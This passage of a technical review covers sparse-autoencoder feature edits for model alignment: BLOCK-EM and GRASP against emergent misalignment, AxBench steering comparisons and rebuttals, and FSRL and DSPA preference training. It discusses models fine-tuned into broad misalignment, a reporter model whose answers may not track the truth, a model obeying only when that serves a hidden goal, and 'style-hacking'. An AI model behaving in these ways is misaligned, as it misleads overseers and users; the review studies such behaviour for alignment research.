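If the unwanted rule still helps the model fit the data after one direction is removed, the model may learn the rule through other directions with longer training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, show this happening. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misaligned elsewhere. By comparing the model before and after, and steering both versions with candidate features, they found 20 SAE features that could cause or repair the misalignment. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

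max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is its activity in the model being trained and z_base is its activity in the original model. If z_base is 1, an activity of 3 costs 4 and an activity of 0.5 costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. A weaker penalty gave a better trade-off. On average across six kinds of harmful training data, it cut misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the trained behaviour fell by about 4%. Penalising random features didn't work, so the choice of features mattered.

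With further passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The SAE was at layer 20 of 32, and misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to get around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the trained model's layer 20 activations with the original model's during text generation. The misalignment signal was therefore already present at layer 20, in directions that the 20 penalised features didn't cover. A new search found more features at that layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

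Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar relapse. They stopped fine-tuning from strengthening a direction found with labelled examples, but misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem with adding a vector during training. If training on the data pushes the model in the opposite direction to the vector, the weights can change to cancel the vector; the trained model responded less to it.

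Better coverage may solve part of this. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP, which fine-tunes a model normally, finds the dominant pattern in the weight changes, and discards that model. If u and v are the output and input directions of the pattern in one weight matrix, GRASP then trains a fresh copy, replacing each gradient g with

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

so that training can barely strengthen the pattern. GRASP does this at every place where LoRA changes the model. After three passes, the coding model gave no misaligned answers and wrote insecure code on 92.3% of prompts, which beats both versions of CAFT.

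GRASP also leaves the original concept in place. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the new link between the concept and the task, since the model may need the concept itself. For instance, a medical model shouldn't infer someone's job from their gender, but it needs to know who can become pregnant.

### Whether more data or a probe would do as well

In the biography experiment, training on balanced data gave the best worst-group accuracy and required no SAE. Marks concedes that getting better data is often simpler and that practitioners should usually try it first.

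With ordinary training, however, a few extra examples may not be enough. Suppose 10 of 10,000 biographies are of female professors or male nurses. A classifier that predicts profession from gender is right 99.9% of the time, and a large network could memorise the exceptions. Counting each exception a thousand times would push training back towards the right rule, but someone would first have to notice that the classifier relies on gender.

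For emergent misalignment, the extra data is easy to get, because anyone can collect good answers to ordinary questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed such answers into the harmful training data. The method with the best overall results used answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. They compared it with other defences, including steering vectors and special prompts, but not with any SAE-based method. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their feature penalty also beat several defences, but they didn't compare it with adding data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a useful test of CAFT, but it is a case where added output data can help separate the unwanted concept.

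A probe is another simple alternative. A gender probe trained on the ambiguous biographies couldn't distinguish gender from profession, just as the profession classifier can't. But researchers could easily find text labelled by gender elsewhere, train a probe on it, and remove the probe's direction without using an SAE. They would have to suspect gender beforehand, though, whereas SHIFT's list of influential features can reveal a cue nobody thought of.

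GRASP weakens that advantage, because it finds the pattern to remove without labels or an SAE. But its guarantee assumes that the unwanted factor dominates the weight changes, and the method can't distinguish an unwanted pattern from one that training was meant to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it, which again requires human judgement.

### Whether a person can recognise the concept

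Gender was an easy concept to recognise because it shows up in pronouns and names. Even then, a person could miss a narrower feature that has absorbed part of it. Choosing the wrong direction can also do harm. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the direction from a copy trained on insecure code increased it. However, the 20 features in *BLOCK-EM* carried over from financial advice to other kinds of bad training data, so how far a direction generalises seems to depend on the model and the method.

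The features that would be most valuable to edit are also the hardest to recognize. In the X-ray example, a doctor might notice that a feature responds to a hospital's label in the corner of the image. For an assistant trained on human ratings, someone would have to tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to the raters", and the two may fire on the same passages. Some of these cases allow an easier check. In the vault example, the owners could ask only about the diamond and check whether the reporter's answer still depends on features for the camera. If it does, they have a reason to distrust the answer, even if they can't find the feature for the diamond itself.

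## AxBench: feature edits against prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can usually name the concept involved and collect examples of it, so they could write a prompt or fine-tune on those examples instead of editing a feature. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which compares these methods on hundreds of concepts. SAE feature edits did much worse than both prompting and fine-tuning. Researchers have since shown that choosing features better makes SAE steering much more effective, though prompting still works better.

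### How the benchmark works

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features with labels written by language models. Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of four layers in two chat models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Because every concept is the label of an SAE feature, the choice of concepts ought to favour SAEs.

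Some methods need examples of a concept as well as its name. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that incorporated it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers served as the contrast. The examples cost less than a cent per concept.

In the steering test, Gemma had to answer everyday instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, while bringing in the concept. There were ten instructions per concept. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

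3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gains nothing by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring. When they amplified a feature for alcohol and asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. With a feature for China amplified, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it did not follow the instruction.

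### The results

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept, that is, distinguishes texts that contain it from texts that don't. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Both columns are averages over the places tested.

| Method | Learns from examples? | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
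|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Yes | 0.741 | n/a |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 0.676 | n/a |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.615 | n/a |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | No | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | Yes | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For the prompting row, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoReFT trains small corrections to the activations without changing the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so its score covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

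Adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction scored 0.165 on average, about what a method would get if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. Clamping, the edit used on Claude 3 Sonnet, scored even lower, at 0.088. Difference in means beat the SAE on about 59% of concepts, but its lead almost disappeared at layer 31 of the larger model.

The gap between SAEs and prompting grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while adding an SAE feature's direction scored between 0.16 and 0.17 on both. Prompting may have improved because larger models are better at following instructions. The 9B prompting result seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for a rerun, against the original 1.075. Clamping the feature improved from about 0.06 to 0.12 but still scored below addition.

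### Poor labels

Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In one example, they turned up a feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and prompted Gemma to explain natural selection. Gemma wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the participants for their energy. The feature apparently relates more to write-ups of successful events than to enjoyment in general.

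The detection scores also suggest that the feature labels are unreliable. When AxBench chose features using examples instead of labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but often it wasn't the one with the matching label. The test was fairly easy, however. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a text's vocabulary was often enough to identify the concept.

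Choosing a feature with examples did not improve steering, which scored 0.157 with examples and 0.165 without them. Linear probes had an even larger gap between detection and steering, with nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores.

A direction that measures a concept exactly can still be bad for steering. Suppose a concept with strength c adds c × (1, 0) to an activation, and something unrelated with strength n adds n × (1, 1), so the activation is (c + n, n). A probe along (1, −1) gets c + n − n = c, which is exactly the concept's strength. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also changes the second coordinate, which the concept never does. The right direction for steering is (1, 0), and difference in means will find it if n has the same average in examples with and without the concept.

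### Features that detect and features that produce

SAE features have separate directions for reading and writing, so this example doesn't fully explain their low scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers another explanation. Some features mostly respond to the model's input, while others mostly affect its output, and labels based on the passages that activate a feature don't show which kind it is.

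To tell them apart, the researchers first compute which tokens a feature's decoder direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output, and list the top 20. The feature's input score is the fraction of the tokens activating it most strongly that are on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up while the model reads the phrase "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, they compute

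(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the unedited model. A feature that makes one of its listed words almost certain to come next scores close to 1.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored high on both.

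A feature at layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

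The researchers then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score:

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, which is true relative to the original AxBench score. But their own unfiltered score was already much higher, and filtering raised it by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

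They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated scores differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, while they averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. If one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and another has 0, 2 and 2, both score zero under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the AxBench scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1 that they present alongside them.

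The filter discards concepts along with features. Even the looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features in the random sample. AxBench's scores for LoRA and LoReFT cover all 500 concepts, including those for which the SAE had no useful feature.

The basic finding is still useful, because the output score takes little compute and needs no examples of the concept. Its weakness for alignment is that it is based on a single next token, so it favours features that promote particular words. Honesty has no obvious word to promote, as "hair" does. A feature that made a model more honest might change which claims the model makes without making any one word much more likely after "In my experience,".

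### Whether readable features steer better

Making SAEs more interpretable may not make them better for editing if the features that are easiest to read aren't the ones that steer best. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs on three small models. They measured interpretability by how well a judge model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature, and they measured steering with AxBench's scoring.

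Interpretability and steering performance were weakly related, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared for SAEs with 500 or more.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to choose features. They turn each one up and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. Features that cause large changes are the candidates for steering. Average steering scores rose for all three models:

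| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in its table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Even the best of these averages is far below AxBench's prompting scores.

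They also argue that interpretability stops mattering once the best features have been selected, because the correlation falls to −0.069. However, that figure is the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection.

### Labels that miss what a feature causes

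A feature can pass a steering test at one strength and have an unexpected effect at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes one such feature in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings". Without an edit, Gemma included a disclaimer in 97% of its answers to questions like "What's a question that fascinates you?" Subtracting the feature's direction, using a vector about a quarter as long as a typical activation, reduced this to 61%, as the label would predict. But Gemma also wrote every answer in the first person plural ("we"), up from 6% before the edit. The answers were as varied and fluent as normal ones, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model.

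In Qwen3 1.7B, turning up a disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers from 88% to 34%, the opposite of the effect its label suggests. The model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. This example is less clean, because 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96, so such checks can miss heavy repetition.

A search through 50 Qwen features found no other clean case, partly because edits usually damaged the text before they were strong enough to change the model's voice. So we don't know how common the problem is.

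Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that testing features one at a time can miss what they do together. Three Qwen features seemed to concern philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes intact, but suppressing all three replaced the content of 4 of 12 recipes with meaningless codes. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the edit, damaged the text in other ways when suppressed but never produced these codes.

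### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 with features labelled from the tags on forum posts. The posts came from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and the features came from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. A feature counted as predicting a tag if it fired on a large enough share of a post's tokens. Their score penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, firing on one post without the tag is penalised about ten times as heavily as missing one post with it. They also required a tag to appear on at least 50 posts and a feature to have an output score above 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum.

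On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. Prompting was still better, and its scores rose too, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than most Neuronpedia labels.

The choice of features seems to explain most of the improvement. The researchers tested 100 random Neuronpedia features with their original labels and got scores about as low as those in AxBench. Features that the new procedure picked steered better than random ones, even when the judge used their original Neuronpedia labels. The researchers tuned the procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, and it also worked on the other layer and forums.

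Dropping the requirement for a minimum output score made only a small difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that few features both detect and produce a concept, because the two studies measure detection differently. Arad and colleagues give a feature a high input score only if it fires on the same words it promotes. A baseball feature that fires on "inning", "pitcher" and "shortstop" while promoting "baseball" would get a low input score despite detecting the topic very well. Looking at whole posts is more likely to find such features.

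### Whether the rebuttal is fair to AxBench

The AxBench paper says that Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every method and every concept. In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen write instead that AxBench used one strength for every feature, whereas they chose a strength for each. Their misunderstanding may come from an appendix that mentions a single constant strength in connection with tuning the training settings. They did choose strengths more carefully, using 20 instructions per feature instead of 10, but the low scores for random features suggest that this made little difference.

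The selection of concepts is a bigger problem. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it. The rebuttal starts with all the features and tags and keeps the pairs that match best, at most 50 per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. This shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well and that forum tags can help find them, but not that someone who needs a particular concept, such as "the user has not agreed to this", will find a feature for it. Many tags didn't make the list, and leaving them out doesn't lower the average.

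The comparison with LoRA has the same flaw, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested prompting again on their own concepts but took the LoRA scores from AxBench, where the concepts were harder. LoRA might also have scored higher on easier concepts like "baseball". AxBench's LoRA baseline was also weak. In November, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reported a score of 0.914 for a small LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, where the original scores were about 0.64. Different training settings could easily account for much of this difference, which shows how much tuning can change a baseline's score.

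The success may also depend on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure and a public set of SAEs for that model.

The judge does seem too strict at times. Turning up a feature labelled "cavalry" made Gemma replace a chicken with a horse, but the judge rated the concept as absent. It also rated Spain as absent when a feature for Spain made the model write in Spanish. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would give somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some measures, but found no clear bias against a particular method. If the judge makes such mistakes with every method, correcting them would raise all the scores but might not change how the methods rank.

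### Steering with many features

AxBench allows an SAE only one feature per concept, but the SAE may have split the concept into several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested methods that combine a hundred or more features. These methods compare feature activity on examples of wanted and unwanted output, rank the features by the difference, and add up the directions of the top ones. Some sets made of the top 50 features and 50 random ones from the next 100 steered better than the top 100, so the ranking does not reliably pick the best features for steering.

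One proposed improvement is to include features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones, since these may be fragments of the same concept. The gains were mostly small. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate for changing a text's sentiment rose by 0.6 to 2 percentage points, depending on the original method. The largest gain in any test was 4.5 points, for making Llama 2 7B's output less toxic.

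Difference in means on the raw activations, which had beaten SAEs in AxBench, changed sentiment successfully 45% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Combinations of SAE features succeeded between 45% and 66% of the time, even before the improvement. On Gemma 2 2B their advantage was smaller, and they had none on a third task, which tests whether the model relies on its memory or on the text it is given. So SAEs can sometimes beat simple steering vectors when researchers combine many features and have labelled examples. Liu and colleagues did not compare SAEs with prompting or fine-tuning.

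Another option is to choose the mixture with an optimiser. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this to make a model write at a chosen level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The sparse version had the best AxBench-style score at five of the six levels, but it beat an optimised version without sparse features by small margins, such as 1.399 to 1.389 at one level. At another, the sparse version scored 0.950, the optimised version without sparse features 0.907, and difference in means 0.752. Most of the sparse version's lead over difference in means seems to come from the optimisation and not from the SAE.

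### What AxBench doesn't measure

AxBench gives a perfect score to a model that fluently works a concept, such as rental equipment, into an explanation of something like natural selection. This is a reasonable test of control, but alignment more often requires removing a tendency or changing what a model does when two aims conflict. None of the 500 concepts tests whether an edit makes a model more honest or less willing to help with a crime.

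The instruction rating is also narrow, because the judge is told to check only whether an answer is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. A steered model could get every fact wrong and still receive the full 2 points, so AxBench scores would not reflect much of the damage that strong edits did to Phi-3 Mini's general ability.

AxBench also does not test whether the control lasts. Wu and colleagues say one reason to study steering is that jailbreaks can get around a prompt and further training can undo fine-tuning, but they try neither against steering in their experiments. A newer test suite on the same 500 concepts, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), adds prompts in other languages, which is a milder test of robustness.

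Resistance matters especially for judging prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train chat models to follow prompts. For ordinary use, that training is a good reason to write a prompt. But a prompt can't be relied on to fix a model that follows instructions only when doing so serves some other goal, the kind of case Wentworth had in mind. Mentioning rental equipment doesn't conflict with any goal of Gemma's, so we can learn little about that case from its compliance here.

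Every test in AxBench starts with a named concept. Prompting, LoRA and difference in means all beat SAEs at steering towards a named concept, but none of them would have produced the list of influential features that researchers inspect in SHIFT.

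## Preference training carried out on features

Preference training can combine fine-tuning with feature edits by freezing the model's weights and learning which SAE features to turn up or down. Nobody has to choose the features by hand, and unlike RLHF, this training leaves a record of which features it changed.

### An adapter that edits features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) call their version Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). It grew out of an experiment in *Alignment does not need to be opaque*, in which a language model played tic-tac-toe. The later version edits layer 12 of the chat models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using public SAEs with about 65,000 and 16,000 features respectively.

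The only part that learns is a single layer of weights, the adapter. It reads the activation x and computes a number for every feature:

u = xW_a + b_a

v_i = sign(u_i) · max(0, |u_i| − τ_i)

Here τ_i is a learned threshold. If τ_i is 0.1, a u_i of 0.3 raises feature i by 0.2, a u_i of −0.3 lowers it by 0.2, and a u_i of 0.05 leaves it unchanged. The method adds v to the feature activities, replaces negative totals with zero, decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error back. A penalty on the size of v discourages unnecessary edits. After training, the adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

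The training data, UltraFeedback, consists of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. In the version that Ferrao and colleagues used, the preferences came from a reward model and not directly from people. Despite its name, FSRL learns from these fixed pairs, using an objective called SimPO. If a is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and b is that of the rejected one, the loss is

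−log σ(10(a − b) − 5)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A model that finds both answers equally likely has a loss of 5.01. If a exceeds b by 0.25, the loss is 2.58.

The table compares FSRL with full fine-tuning on the same objective. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of a model's answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's answers, adjusted for length.

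| Model | Training | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 6.99 | 55.8% | 53.5% | 30.1% | 8.5% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 61.4% | 4.4% | 50.3% | – |
| | FSRL | 2.58 | 56.1% | 7.1% | 42.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 6.09 | 61.0% | 75.7% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 59.4% | 77.8% | 58.2% | – |
| | FSRL | 2.46 | 62.1% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.2% |

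FSRL came close to full fine-tuning on the training objective with the small model and beat it with the large one. Fixed steering vectors built from the same kind of data got no lower than 5.39 on the small model, so letting the edits depend on the token helps.

But the edited models were close to useless. Asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 2B model ran words together, scattered formatting marks through the text and made up names. The 9B model lost all its ability to solve school mathematics problems, while the fully fine-tuned 9B model kept it. The apparent gains on MMLU probably don't reflect greater knowledge. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports 52% for the same 2B chat model without any edit, so the 30% in the table may largely reflect answers in the wrong format.

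Ferrao and colleagues suspect that SimPO partly caused the damage, because it has no explicit penalty for drifting from the original model. An earlier version of FSRL scored 44% on GSM8K at nearly the same preference loss, so the damage is not inevitable. However, that version edited 360 features per token and used an SAE whose features had no published labels, which defeats the purpose of the method.

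### Style features and alignment features

To see what the adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their Neuronpedia labels. "Alignment" features related to topics like honesty, ethics, flattery and refusal, while "style" features related to things like punctuation, lists, capital letters and code formatting.

In the 2B model, style features made up 19% of active features before training and about 50% with the adapter. The share of alignment features fell by 44%. Ferrao and colleagues describe this as suppressing alignment concepts in favour of style, but much of the fall occurs because the shares must add up to 100%. If style grows from 19% to 50% of the total, the combined share of all other features must drop from 81% to 50%, a fall of about 38%.

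A better test is to cancel the adapter's edits to one category and see how much the preference loss rises:

| Edits cancelled | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without its edits to style features, the 2B adapter did slightly worse than a model that assigns both answers equal probability. Per feature, cancelling style edits reduced performance about 37 times as much as cancelling alignment edits in the 2B model, and between five and six times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking": training improves the presentation of answers because the preference data rewards it, whether or not the content improves.

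### Is this a fact about preferences or about labels?

The sorting was unreliable. One of the researchers checked 300 labels per category and model, and agreed with only about 55% of the labels that the language model had called alignment-related. For the 9B model, the language model missed 44 of the 67 labels that the researcher considered stylistic. Ferrao and colleagues recalculated the ratios assuming that wrongly included features contribute nothing, and the ratios still favored style, by factors of about 22 and 3.

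That check depends on the labels being accurate. The researcher judged whether "mathematical notation" is a label about style, not whether the feature had anything to do with mathematical notation. Neuronpedia's labels, which had already proved unreliable in AxBench, had no quality scores here. They are also a poor guide to a feature's effects, especially in the first half of a model, where the adapter works. The 2B adapter increased the activation of the same features for questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s, and the features' labels (legal terms, document beginnings and mathematical notation) don't explain their role in those answers.

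Dividing by the number of features also favours the more active category. On three standard benchmarks, style features accounted for roughly half of the SAE's total activity in the 2B model and a fifth or less in the 9B model. Cancelling edits to such active features might do a lot of damage even if the training had nothing to do with style. A fairer comparison would be to cancel edits to random features with the same total activity.

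Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that couldn't edit style features. The 2B adapter's loss fell only to 3.90, but the 9B adapter's fell to 2.62, still lower than with full fine-tuning. So the larger model could satisfy the preferences without editing the features labelled as style. This doesn't show that it did so without changing style, because some of the features that control style evidently had other labels. Even the restricted 2B adapter produced showy prose, beginning one answer with "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry".

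The restriction raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.1% to 60.1% in the 2B model but only from 62.1% to 62.8% in the 9B model. AlpacaEval scores recovered slightly, to 2.9% and 5.6%, but remained far below those of the unedited models.

Studies of the preference data independently support part of the finding. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies SAEs to numerical summaries of the answers in six datasets, without looking inside the model under training. Five to ten simple concepts, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers, explain much of what raters preferred. In a later version, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the concepts vary with the dataset. Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets dislike them. Some preferences concern substance. Users of LMArena,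 a site where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

FSRL is probably right that preference data rewards style, but the claim that training favours style *over honesty* is much weaker. A punctuation feature is easy to recognise from the passages that activate it, but the passages that activate a feature for correct answers could seem unrelated, and the feature could end up in neither category. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives examples of features associated with preferred answers, including one for ethical considerations.

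It is also unclear how much FSRL reveals about ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, and on the 9B model it preserved an ability that the adapter destroyed, so the two methods may have satisfied the same preferences in different ways. A more direct test would be to run the SAE on the fully fine-tuned model and look for the same shift towards style.

### DSPA: lowering features that are already active

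*DSPA* (Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment; Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gets much better text with a simpler method that trains no adapter. It builds a table of which response features go with rejected answers for different kinds of prompt, then turns those features down.

The method uses one SAE in an early layer to describe the prompt and another in a later layer to edit the response. For prompt feature i and response feature j, the table entry is

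A_ij = average of g_i · (r_j⁺ − r_j⁻)

over all the training examples. Here g_i is 1 if feature i is unusually common in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and r_j⁺ and r_j⁻ are the shares of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers on which feature j is active. Suppose feature i is common in a quarter of the prompts. If feature j is active on 4% of the tokens in preferred answers to those prompts and 10% in rejected ones, the entry is 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.015.

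For a new prompt, DSPA takes four steps:

1. Find the 32 prompt features that are active on the most tokens.
2. Add up their rows of the table.
3. Select the 16 response features with the lowest totals.
4. At each token of the response, lower whichever of the 16 are active by a fifth of the strongest feature's activity, stopping at zero.

If the strongest activity is 50, the reduction is 10. A selected feature at 25 falls to 15, one at 6 falls to zero, and an inactive one stays inactive. This makes the edit far gentler than clamping a feature to a high value on every token.

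Wedgwood and colleagues compared DSPA with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of answers. All the models had already been through supervised fine-tuning on conversations. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended tasks that a judge model scores out of 10. Each cell in the table gives the MT-Bench score followed by the AlpacaEval percentage.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
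|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 / 17.5 | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.12 / 13.5 |
| Prompting | 3.84 / 15.3 | 4.60 / 22.5 | 3.88 / 11.7 |
| Fixed set of SAE features | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 3.24 / 8.6 |
| Dense steering vector | 4.32 / 16.9 | 4.36 / 18.9 | 4.48 / 13.0 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.3 | 5.02 / 20.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |
| DPO | 4.36 / 15.8 | 5.05 / 17.4 | 5.52 / 24.6 |

DSPA improved MT-Bench scores for all three models and changed MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using the prompt to choose features seems to matter, because editing the same features on every prompt made the models worse.

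DSPA compares less well with DPO than the Gemma results suggest. DPO lowered both Gemma models' scores on AlpacaEval, which suggests poor training settings, and Wedgwood and colleagues say they tuned it only lightly. On Qwen3, where DPO clearly worked, DSPA's improvement was about half as large as DPO's on MT-Bench and 39% as large on AlpacaEval.

DSPA's advantage is clearer when data or computing power is scarce. With only 250 preference pairs, it scored 4.82 on Gemma 2 9B and 4.69 on Qwen3, against 4.10 and 4.34 for DPO. On the full data for Qwen3, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four GPUs, while building the DSPA table took about a fifteenth of the time on one GPU. By a rough count of arithmetic operations, the difference is only about threefold, so much of the gap in time comes from the hardware and software. These compute figures also exclude training the SAEs, which the researchers had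 fine-tuned on conversations for the main experiments. The fine-tuning made a substantial difference on Gemma 2 9B.

Wedgwood and colleagues also examined the most favoured and most disfavoured features in the table. Of the 50 most disfavoured in Gemma 2 9B, 34 concerned managing conversation, such as polite openings and filler phrases, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one of the 50 concerned formatting. This supports the view that preferences are largely about manner, but conflicts with the FSRL results on what kind of manner. The method may favour such features, since averaging over many prompts brings out features that are common across them.

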